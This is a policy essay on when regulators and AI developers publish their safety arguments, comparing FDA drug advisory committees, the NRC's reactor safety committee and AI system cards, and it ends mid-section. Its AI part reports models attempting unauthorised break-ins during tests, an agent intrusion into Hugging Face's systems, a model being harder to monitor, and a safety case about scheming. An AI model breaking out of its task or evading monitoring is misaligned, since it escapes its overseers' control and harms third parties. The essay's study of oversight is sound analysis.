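The committee voted 7 to 2 for AMX0035. Some members thought the additional data strengthened the evidence only modestly, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *FDA Advisory Committee Supports Approval of AMX0035 for ALS* (2022). The FDA approved the drug the same month. A larger trial later failed to show a benefit, and Amylyx withdrew the drug from the market.

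### Pressure in an open meeting

The vote may have changed because of the new analyses, or because different people voted, with nine members taking part in September and ten in March. The result also fits the pattern in Daval and colleagues' study, where every drug that lost a first vote and got a second one won the second. The FDA may call a second meeting mainly when it is already inclined to approve, and members may take the meeting as a sign that it is.

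Patients were a third influence. People with ALS spoke at the meeting, and the patient group I AM ALS, in its statement on the 7–2 vote (2022), told supporters that "Your voices and your stories are being heard" and asked them to keep urging the FDA to apply the flexibility that the agency's guidelines promise for the disease. Committee members also met while Congress was still investigating the approval of aducanumab, which the same agency scientists and outside advisers had reviewed, as Associated Press reported in *FDA panel backs much-debated ALS drug in rare, 2nd review* (2022).

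Some of this was legitimate. Someone with a fatal disease can reasonably accept a drug that may not work, and the panel's experts cannot make that judgement for him. But his willingness to take the risk does not show that the drug slows the disease. The committee had to judge whether the data showed effectiveness, and on that question a patient's account of his own case adds little to a placebo-controlled trial.

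If the meeting were closed, companies and patient groups could still lobby officials in private, but critics would no longer hear what they said. An open meeting at least lets a reader compare the patients' appeals with the members' reasons for voting yes.

The failed trial supports the staff's doubts about AMX0035, but it does not prove that the approval was unreasonable, because nobody had those results when the FDA made its decision in September 2022. The staff had identified the weakness in the evidence and published it in time for the committee and the agency to consider it, and both decided to take the risk.

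### The drugs compared with a reactor review

The ACRS publicly disagreed with NRC staff about Terrestrial Energy's design criteria before the staff had finished their evaluation, which makes the case a useful comparison. The table applies the five conditions to that dispute and to both drugs.

| Condition | Aducanumab | AMX0035, second meeting | Terrestrial Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can see the argument | The case for full approval only | Yes, in separate papers | They could read the ACRS's objections, but not the criteria |
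| They have time to examine it | Two days before the vote | Two business days before the vote | Several months before the staff's evaluation |
| They can put an objection to someone | At the meeting, or in writing before the papers appeared | At the meeting | The ACRS put its own objections to the staff |
| Someone must answer | No, though Dunn explained the approval to the chair | No, though staff answered the company's claims | The staff answered the ACRS in writing |
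| The decision can still change | Yes for full approval; no by the time the public heard of accelerated approval | Yes | Yes |
| **Outcome** | Approved against the advice | Approved in line with the second vote | Staff stood by their draft |

The reactor review was best at answering its advisers, because the staff replied to the ACRS while the committee could still respond. The FDA's advisers on aducanumab didn't learn why the agency had departed from their advice until the approval was final. But an outside engineer could not judge whether the ACRS or the staff was right without seeing the criteria. The FDA's procedure was much better for outsiders, since anyone could read both sides of the dispute over Study 301.

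None of the three reviews ended with the regulator adopting the critics' position. But this is a small and unusual selection. Two of the reviews became well known because the FDA's decisions were controversial, and a case where a company corrected a mistake before the meeting would attract much less attention.

### Whether publication changed the decisions

The aducanumab case offers the best evidence about what caused a decision to change, because Congress obtained so many internal papers. Before the committee met, the neurologists favoured full approval. The FDA instead granted accelerated approval and set a deadline of August 2029 for the follow-up trial. The committee may not explain the difference.

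The dates suggest that the advisory committee's vote did not lead directly to accelerated approval. The FDA went on considering full approval for five months after the vote. According to the House committees, it turned to accelerated approval only after the internal council gave an unfavourable view in April. The council's minutes record a long argument about the trials but do not mention the advisory committee. Dunn wrote in his memorandum that the FDA had considered the advisers' discussion of the conflicting results, but he was writing to thank the committee's chair, so he had a reason to be generous. The vote may still have led officials to consult the council.

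Even if the vote changed the outcome, that would not show that publication did. Massie had reached his conclusion 14 months before the FDA posted his review, and the committee would have received it anyway. Crediting publication would require an outsider who found something in the papers that the staff and members had both missed, and an official who acted on it. The aducanumab record contains no clear example. Public Citizen's complaint comes closest, but it concerned how the FDA had worked with Biogen and led to an inquiry, not a different decision on the drug.

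The studies of committee votes cover only products that went to a committee, so they cannot fill this gap. Comparing these products with others would not fill it either. Committees receive the FDA's hardest cases, so a higher rate of refusals or delays might reflect weaker evidence rather than the effect of a public meeting.

The FDA could find out more by choosing half of its meetings at random and posting their documents ten business days ahead instead of two, while committee members received theirs at the usual time. If outsiders raised more technical objections before the meetings with earlier posting, and staff or members took them up, the extra days would be the likely cause. The agency could start with its next meeting, but it holds few drug meetings at present, so a clear answer could take years.

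## Who decides whether a public review takes place

The FDA held no advisory committee meeting on a drug between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. It writes briefing documents for these meetings, so for about nine months outsiders had no such documents to read before the agency decided on a drug. Outsiders could ask for a meeting, but only a federal official can call one.

The NRC has less freedom, because Congress requires the ACRS to review every new power reactor. But the commissioners appoint the committee's members and decide which other topics it may review. Since 2025 the committee has also discussed draft rules with NRC staff in private.

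### The fall in FDA meetings

According to BioSpace, Jefferies counted seven FDA advisory committee meetings in 2025, compared with an average of 12 a year from 2021 to 2024 and five in 2020, during the pandemic. Fierce Biotech reported a steeper fall, of 65 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If the FDA held seven meetings in 2025, there would have been about 20 in 2024, so either 2024 was unusually busy or the two sources counted different kinds of meeting.

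At the last drug meeting before the gap, in July 2025, a committee opposed using Rexulti, a psychiatric drug, for post-traumatic stress disorder. Two months later George Tidmarsh, who then ran the FDA's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings on specific drugs. "I don't think they're needed," he told a group of product developers. He appeared to back away from this in a later interview. He resigned in early November during an investigation into his personal conduct.

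Jefferies described Tidmarsh's proposal as an FDA decision to phase out these meetings, which probably overstates it. Tidmarsh had spoken only of considering the change, and the committee that met in April 2026 reviewed two specific cancer drugs. The FDA has since consulted committees on Moderna's flu vaccine and four peptides. Staffing may explain part of the gap. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's work on cancer drugs, retired suddenly at the end of 2025, and a hiring freeze had already left one committee short of specialists in May.

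The FDA can stop holding advisory committee meetings without adopting a formal policy. If officials call no meetings, they make no announcement that critics could object to, and they do not have to explain why a particular drug received no public review.

### Officials' reasons for holding fewer meetings

Tidmarsh called the reviews redundant and said they took "a tremendous amount of work for the company and for the FDA". In early 2026 a senior FDA official told reporters that the meetings were costly and slow, and that they "often use oomph and flash instead of scientific truth".

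The complaint about the workload is fair, since both sides spend weeks on long papers. But the FDA already limits that workload by sending only some products to a committee.

The complaint that committee meetings cause delay is weaker. The FDA approved Moderna's flu vaccine on the expected date despite the committee meeting, and it delayed its decision on camizestrant to review further analyses.

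An advisory committee meeting shows the public the FDA staff's doubts before the agency decides, even when the members add nothing new. The agency usually acts in line with the committee's vote, which gives some support to the argument that meetings are redundant because committees only repeat what the staff have already concluded. But the staff sometimes disagree among themselves, as they did over aducanumab, and then the committee has no single conclusion to repeat.

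Patients' appeals may have helped AMX0035 win its second vote, but a presentation that one member called one-sided did not persuade the aducanumab committee. The FDA could reduce the influence of showmanship by giving sponsors less time to present and its own statisticians more.

The official made his complaint while discussing a dispute that might have suited a committee. The company uniQure is developing a Huntington's disease gene therapy that doctors deliver into the brain. The FDA wanted a trial in which some patients would have a sham procedure for comparison, and this demand had caused much debate. Whether the extra certainty justifies a sham procedure is partly a scientific question and partly an ethical one. FDA committees sometimes discuss trial design, and patients could have spoken at a meeting.

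Senior officials had also complained that committees were too close to the industry. In April 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced limits on drug company employees serving as members. Closeness to the industry is a reason to change who sits on a committee, which the FDA can do without cancelling the meeting.

In the summer of 2025 the FDA tried another format, the expert panel, holding one on the use of a common class of antidepressants during pregnancy and another on hormone therapy for the menopause. Medical experts and others who follow the agency criticised both as one-sided. Diana Zuckerman, who had spoken at the aducanumab meeting, told BioSpace, "It seemed they didn't want any real difference of opinion." Neither panel reviewed a company's application, so even a well-balanced panel would not have shown the public the case for approving a particular new drug.

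### Publishing refusal letters instead

In September 2025, the FDA began publishing its refusal letters for unapproved drugs. These letters have two advantages over a committee meeting. They give the agency's final reasons, whereas staff may still change their minds after writing a briefing document. The FDA can also publish letters about drugs that never went to a committee.

But a letter comes after the decision and leaves out the sponsor's side of the argument. The FDA also writes one only when it refuses to approve a drug, so a critic who feared that it was about to approve a weak one would have nothing to read before the decision.

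The letters are most useful when a company applies again, and a committee meeting on the second application could start from the faults they list. But readers cannot count on seeing the letters, because the FDA can stop publishing them, as it did for a time in 2026.

### How Executive Order 14300 reduced the ACRS's work

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, on 23 May 2025 to speed up reactor licensing. According to the order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for guarding against remote risks without enough regard for the downsides of doing so, and ordered it to decide on each new reactor within 18 months.

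Section 4(b) of the order requires the NRC to reduce the ACRS's personnel and functions to the minimum needed for its legal duties, and to focus the committee's reviews of permits and licences on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The order contains no estimate of how much time the committee had added to licensing, but the committee's reviews came late in the process, so there was some time to save.

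The commissioners decided that the law gives the committee two basic duties, to review new reactors and to review proposed safety standards. The ACRS's *Summary Report* (2025) on its July meeting sets out what this meant for its other work:

| The committee still reviews | The committee reviews only if the Commission tells it to |
|---|---|
| Applications for new reactors | Licence renewals for existing reactors |
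| Proposed safety standards | Most other changes to existing licences |
| The first use of a new method or fuel to raise a plant's power | The NRC's research on reactor safety |
| The restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan | Topics that the members choose themselves |
| Naval reactors, on request | |

The committee removed five licence renewals from its schedule, including those for Diablo Canyon in California and Dresden in Illinois. It also dropped a review of new digital controls at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania. NRC staff still examine all of these, but independent experts will no longer question the staff and the plant's owner at a public meeting.

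Losing the power to choose topics may matter more. Congress wanted the committee to find dangers that the regulations had missed, but members who notice one at an existing plant now need the commissioners' permission to review it.

The commissioners sometimes refer problems at older plants to the committee. They asked it to look into a chemical reaction that is damaging the concrete at Seabrook in New Hampshire, and members visited the site and held a public meeting. Gregory Halnon, the committee's chairman, told the commissioners in June 2026 that the owner had the problem under control, according to the NRC's transcript. But the commissioners already knew about the concrete, and they are less likely to refer a problem that their own staff have overlooked.

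Halnon also said of independence under these rules, "We make independent decisions, but we do have constraints." He named the constraints as the Atomic Energy Act, the executive order and the Commission's expectations.

### How the committee chooses what to examine

The committee wrote a checklist soon after the order and published it as a flow chart on its website. Members first ask whether the law requires them to review a document. If it does, they look for anything "unique, novel and noteworthy" and spend most of their time on that.

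Trump's order covers "novel or noteworthy" issues, so an old problem would qualify if it were serious enough. The committee's own phrase, read literally, requires an issue to be both new and important. A familiar type of pump with a poor safety record would therefore meet the order's test but not the committee's. The difference may be small in practice, because members still consider how familiar parts fit into the whole plant, but the committee could remove the doubt by copying the order's wording.

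Halnon said that every member used to read a document before the committee decided whether to review it. Now one member with the right expertise reads it and makes a recommendation, which the committee discusses. This allows the committee to handle five or six documents at a meeting. In July 2025 it considered recommendations on seven technical reports from companies.

This saves much reading, but if the expert misses something, the other members may never look at the document. Outsiders can read the checklist and see which documents the committee declined to review. They could check its choices more easily if it also published a sentence or two on why it declined each one.

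The clearest reduction was at Kemmerer, where the committee held three meetings instead of the seven it had planned. The committee still raised many detailed questions in its letter, so the shorter review was not superficial, but nobody can say what members would have found in the other four meetings.

Halnon warned the commissioners not to read too much into the falling number of meetings. The committee had become more efficient, but it had also finished several large pieces of work.

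### Private discussions of draft rules

The ACRS used to hear about draft rules from NRC staff at public subcommittee meetings. In July 2025 its executive director told members that the committee would change its procedures to allow closed discussions with the staff about material such as the wording of rules. She listed this among the changes resulting from the executive order, although section 4(b) does not mention closed meetings.

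Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, objected at the same meeting. He said that staff had shared draft rules in public subcommittee meetings for 50 years, and that the public would now lose this information. He also objected to the fixed schedules for new reactors and urged members to tell the commissioners if they ran out of time. The committee's summary records his objections but no reply.

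A year later the committee reviewed a large set of changes to the rules on reactor licensing, oversight and siting. In its letter, the ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), it acknowledged "a number of closed Subcommittee Engagements with the staff over the past six months". The main dates were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About January to July 2026 | Members discuss the changes with staff in private |
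| 8–9 July | The full committee discusses the proposed rule with staff |
| 16 July | The NRC publishes the proposed rule |
| 24 July | The committee sends its letter |
| 31 August | The period for public comments ends |
| 26 February 2027 | Planned date of the final rule |

The last two dates come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). Outsiders had more than five weeks to read the committee's advice and send comments.

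In its letter, the committee supported the rule in general but warned that the NRC had changed so much, so quickly, that parts of the rule might contradict each other. It also found a gap in the draft guidance on siting. A company would have to estimate how much radiation could escape in an accident if its safety equipment failed. The guidance covers a loss of cooling, but the committee could not tell whether it also covers a sudden increase in the chain reaction when the reactor does not shut down. In some very small reactors, that accident could be much worse. Any engineer who agreed could have made the same point to the NRC before the end of August.

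Outsiders could not learn from the letter what happened in the six months before it. Members may have persuaded the staff to correct serious mistakes, or raised a concern and then dropped it. The committee also did not ask the staff to reply to the letter.

**Example – A limit that nobody can explain**

A regulator drafts a rule that would let small reactors rely on outside air for emergency cooling. At a closed meeting, a member of its advisory committee points out that very hot air may not carry away enough heat. The staff agree and add a condition limiting the design to sites where the temperature stays below 40 degrees.

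The regulator publishes the proposed rule with the condition but not the reason for it. The committee's letter supports the rule but does not mention the temperature, because members consider the matter settled.

A company that wants to build in a desert complains that the limit is arbitrary. An engineer who lives near the site suspects that the limit has something to do with cooling, but she has no calculation to support this. The official who added the limit has moved to another job, and his successor removes it.

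The closed meeting had worked well, because the member found a real fault and the staff corrected it. If the regulator had published a short record of the discussion along with the rule, the engineer could have used it to defend the limit.

Consulting the committee early makes sense because staff can change a draft more easily before they have settled on it. Staff may speak less freely about unfinished work in public, and a company might start to design a plant around draft wording that the NRC later drops. But if Lyman is right that staff shared drafts in public for 50 years, these difficulties were manageable.

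David Petti, the vice chairman, gave the commissioners an argument for open meetings. He said that members of the public do not always follow the technical issues but appreciate the committee because they see it challenge applicants and staff. They cannot see this in a closed meeting.

The NRC could publish the slides and a summary of each closed discussion when it publishes the proposed rule. This would keep most of the benefit of early advice, and there is much less reason to keep the discussion private once the rule's wording is public.

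Some topics get even less discussion. In July 2025 one member reported that he had spoken informally to the staff about a rule on standards for reactor safety systems and planned nothing further. Reviewing proposed safety standards is one of the two duties the commissioners said the committee must keep.

### The two NRC rules of 2026

In 2026 the NRC wrote many of these changes into its regulations through two direct final rules, a fast procedure like the one the FDA tried in 2001. If anyone submits a significant adverse comment, such as one that challenges the rule's reasoning, the NRC withdraws the rule and must address the comments before issuing a new one.

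| | Rule on advisory committee procedures | Rule on the ACRS's functions |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 11 August 2026 | 17 November 2026 |
| Deadline for comments | 10 September 2026 | 17 December 2026 |
| Effective date, if the NRC receives no significant adverse comments | 26 October 2026 | 1 February 2027 |

The dates in the first column come from the NRC (2026) and those in the second from The Vanguard USA.

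The NRC used the same procedure for a rule due to take effect in January 2026 and received eleven comments. It decided that some of them, about protecting plants against aircraft impacts, were significant and adverse, and it withdrew that part of the rule. The agency decides which comments are significant, but it has to respond to any it accepts as significant.

The November rule ends the requirement for the Commission to send licence renewals to the ACRS. It also ends the committee's three-yearly reviews of NRC safety research. The Commission can still ask the committee for a particular review.

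The rule also takes away the committee's right to an answer when it recommends that the Commission start work on a new safety rule. Until now, the Commission had to respond within 90 days. Members can presumably still mention the idea in a letter about something else, but the commissioners could ignore it.

The NRC excluded some subjects that it considers unrelated or only loosely related to a plant's safety, including physical security and emergency response outside the site. Yet in 2025 the committee wrote a letter about TerraPower's method for deciding how large an area around its plant needs an emergency plan. It is unclear whether the committee could review a similar method under the new rule. People who live near a reactor may think the size of that area matters to their safety.

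The NRC estimates that the rule will save $16.1 million in total, or about $390,000 a year after discounting. NRC Chairman Ho Nieh said the change focuses the committee's expertise where it matters most, and Halnon also spoke in favour of it.

The August rule aligns the NRC's advisory committee regulations with the government-wide regulations GSA issued in December 2025. It generally exempts subcommittees that report only to their parent committee from the openness requirements. The ACRS's subcommittees do much of its fact-finding, so the NRC could hold a large part of a review in private and still comply, as long as the full committee met in public at the end.

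The rule gives the public earlier access to meeting papers than the FDA's guidance does. Under it, the NRC should post supporting materials as soon as they are available or when it gives them to the members. If the FDA did the same, the public would have weeks to read a briefing document that contained nothing confidential.

The same rule makes it easier for companies to ask for secrecy, because they will no longer have to describe the harm that publication would cause. The NRC explained that the law does not require this description and that in 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a test based on competitive harm. But officials must still weigh a company's need for protection against the public's right to understand a decision, which will be harder if the company has not explained what it stands to lose.

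### The size of the committee

According to the ACRS's *737th Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), the committee had nine members when it met on 8 July 2026: Halnon, Petti, Craig Harrington, Annie Kammerer, Walter Kirchner, Robert Martin, Scott Palmtag, Thomas Roberts and Matthew Sunseri. Halnon recalled twelve members when he joined five or six years earlier. The NRC accepted applications from new candidates until 30 July.

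The law sets no minimum size for the committee. The November rule would set a minimum of seven members, so the Commission could leave the next two vacancies unfilled. Members work part-time and can give only a limited number of days. Halnon said they have time to spare now because there are few applications, but would have to work out how to cope if many more arrived. A smaller committee would have less time for each reactor and might have nobody who knows a particular coolant or fuel well.

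A future Commission could reverse these rules and let the committee choose its own topics again, but it might lose that option if Congress writes the executive order's limits on the ACRS into law. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would do this, the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act, and it is now before the Senate.

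## What AI developers publish, and when

The main safety document for a new AI model is usually its system card, in which the developer reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Developers normally publish it on release day, and no outside committee meets to discuss it first.

Developers give a few selected outside organisations private access to test a model before its release. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let evaluators work inside the company. These reviewers can object before a release, but the public normally cannot read the developer's full argument at that stage.

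### The dates of three releases

The table counts days from the model's first release outside the company.

| Model and first release | Document | Date | Days from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), 3 September 2026 | Warning about its abilities | 7 August | 27 before |
| | Argument that its safeguards are sufficient | 1 September | 2 before |
| | System card | 3 September | Same day |
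| | First revision of the card | 9 September | 6 after |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic), 1 September 2026 | System card | 1 September | Same day |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 5 February 2026 | System card | 6 February or earlier | At most 1 after |
| | Risk report | 10 February | 5 after |
| | Outside review of the risk report | 12 March | 35 after |

OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Most users therefore received the model after the system card was public, and OpenAI could still have delayed that wider release if someone had found a serious fault.

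### What OpenAI argued about Astra

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for handling dangerous abilities. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and promised tests by government agencies and selected safety organisations. It did not invite public comment or give a date for its decision.

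OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and set out the case for release. OpenAI considered two ways in which Astra could cause severe harm: criminals might use it, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised. The company argued that its safeguards sufficiently reduced both risks. Its evidence included these results:

- Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests that tried to get round its cybersecurity safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, refused 59 per cent.
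- In a simulated cybersecurity test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs, when it should have been solving its task. Astra never did.

This was an argument as well as a list of tests, so a critic could have disputed the reasoning two days before the release. But OpenAI kept most of the details for the system card.

The 1 September post also left out the finding that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. This affects the argument because OpenAI described monitoring of the model's reasoning as a second layer of protection in case Astra misbehaved. OpenAI disclosed the finding two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026). The company explained that the finding came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall.

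That is a serious answer, but the public learned of the problem and the answer on the day the release began. The problem was not hard to spot, and Patience (2026) pointed it out the next day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records further changes after release. On 9 September the company clarified how the simulated break-in test related to Astra's training. It also expanded its discussion of the limits of such tests and acknowledged that seeing no failures does not establish a model's reliability in other settings. A careful reader of the 1 September figures might have asked about both points. On 22 September OpenAI corrected scores on a health benchmark because it had set up the test wrongly.

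It is unclear from the log whether outside readers prompted any of these changes. OpenAI did not explain in any of its three posts how to raise an objection, and it did not promise to answer one.

### What Anthropic argued about its models

Anthropic published its main argument about Claude Opus 4.6 after people had begun using the model. The argument appeared in a separate report on sabotage risk, which the change log in the model's *System Card* (2026) dates to 10 February. Sabotage risk is the risk that the model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe, and Anthropic argued that it was "very low but not negligible".

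METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published its review of the report on 12 March, five weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's criticisms could still affect Anthropic's next report or its safeguards, but not the decision to release the model.

Anthropic assessed the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5, which is the risk that the model acts against its developer's intentions, partly by comparing it with an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, the new model was not more capable overall than Fable 5, and Anthropic found no new reason for concern.

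Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work if the earlier assessment was sound, but otherwise its mistakes carry over to the new assessment. A critic of Opus 5 therefore also needs to examine the evidence on Fable 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, covers two versions of the same model with different levels of protection. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anyone who wants to dispute its release has to judge whether those safeguards work, as well as how capable the model is.

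### Use inside the company comes first

A company normally publishes a system card long after its own staff have started using the model. OpenAI was using Astra internally by 7 August, when it paused some of that work. It published the system card 27 days later.

OpenAI explained in the card that its framework also required safeguards for internal use. It had introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use before the model becomes widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI's experience with internal use then shaped the safeguards for customers. The precautions may be sensible, but outsiders first read this description of them on release day.

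The delay matters because some accidents happen before release. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught this incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, also pointed out that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and its response to warning signs, which a tester with access only to the model cannot examine.

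Apollo hopes to do more of this inside work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its argument about timing does not depend on who does the work. A safety argument published a month before release would still come too late to affect the first internal use.

### Private testing before release

Developers rarely give outside testers much time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing periods that companies and testers have made public. miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked only some of the entries, so the figures below are a rough guide. They leave out many releases for which nobody disclosed the length of testing.

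| Model | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days of access |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access 4 weeks before release; 3 weeks of testing |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before release |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
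| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days of testing |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which miclchen quotes, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. METR had access to GPT-5 for about that long before its release. The other periods in the table are much shorter.

Reviewers who get access to a model shortly before its release may not have time to finish their review. Apollo Research received a version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, 12 days before the release, and a newer one two days later. It decided not to give a formal assessment because developing the right experiments would have taken significant time.

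OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, could not properly test the final version. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's own statement that the fix had worked.

In both cases the company released the model anyway. Private testers can persuade a developer to change its plans, but outsiders cannot tell how strongly the testers objected unless they or the company publish the exchange.

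**Example – An objection that nobody hears**

A company has built an AI model that helps pharmacists check prescriptions. Before releasing it, the company gives a testing firm one week with the model. The testers notice that almost all the company's own test cases involve adults and warn that the model may miss overdoses in children.

The company replies that a pharmacist would notice such a mistake and releases the model on schedule. It writes in the system card that outside experts tested the model. The testers' contract bars them from publishing their warning.

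A pharmacist at a children's hospital reads the card that afternoon and also cannot tell whether the testers approved the model, ran out of time or objected. If she had seen the company's reply a week earlier, she could have explained that a tenfold overdose for a baby may look like a normal adult dose.

The company heard the right objection before it decided, but the person best able to correct its answer didn't know it had given one.

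### The promise of embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised closer review by embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company and see much of what its own staff see. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed first. Sam Altman, his counterpart at OpenAI, then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Some legal duties will begin when New York's RAISE Act on advanced AI takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 will require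 audits from 2028.

Companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that trade secrets would reach their rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

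On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

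OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two other evaluators. Apollo's terms at OpenAI come from the announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Whether models could work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this |
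| Access | Similar to that of staff who assess risk | Limited to a narrow investigation | Selected models, records and researchers |
| Company's approval to publish | Not required | Required | Not required for findings in general |
| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may question them in public | Anthropic must approve the report | OpenAI may request them for confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

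Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information is missing, which they could not learn from an ordinary system card.

The other three organisations working with OpenAI have different tasks. METR will examine a model's alignment during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. That work may be valuable, but it is closer to consultancy than to an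 audit for the public.

Critics say OpenAI has given less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them.

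OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements as a voluntary step with credible partners but agreed they fall short of the pledge. Employees are less likely to share a safety concern if the company will hear about the conversation first.

Independence is another concern, because AI companies choose their own evaluators, whereas a sponsor at the FDA has no say over who sits on the committee. Anthropic is also paying for an evaluation by Faculty, which is owned by Accenture, a consultancy that has had a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

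Anthropic prefers review by evaluators to full publication because some of the evidence could help malicious people or competitors. It wants evaluators to examine that evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. This is a good reason not to publish every test result, but it does not explain why the company could not publish the argument itself before a release, with the sensitive parts removed.

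Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to confirm or refute them and publish the results. Outsiders could then check whether the evaluators had tested the claims that matter. The terms reported so far mostly concern what evaluators may see and publish, rather than whether a release must wait for their findings.

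### An outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

When a company publishes a safety argument in full, anyone can examine it without being invited to work inside the company. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent three months looking for weaknesses in it, as they report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

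DeepMind wanted to show that the model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It argued as follows:

1. To cause severe harm in this way, a model would need to conceal its actions as well as the most skilled humans can. It would also need situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances.
2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show both abilities at the necessary level.
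3. The model therefore cannot cause severe harm in this way.

If the first two statements are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind did not have to prove the model had good intentions, which would have been much harder. The reviewers praised the company for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests.

#### How the reviewers worked

They used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases. A reviewer separates the claims, arguments and evidence, then looks for "defeaters", doubts that could overturn a step. The aim is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

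Six people each worked about one day a week. They first read the safety case separately and noted their concerns, so that the first person to speak would not influence the rest. They then checked its scope and logic, worked out how the model might cause harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, they wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model.

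DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers relied on public documents.

#### The weaknesses they found

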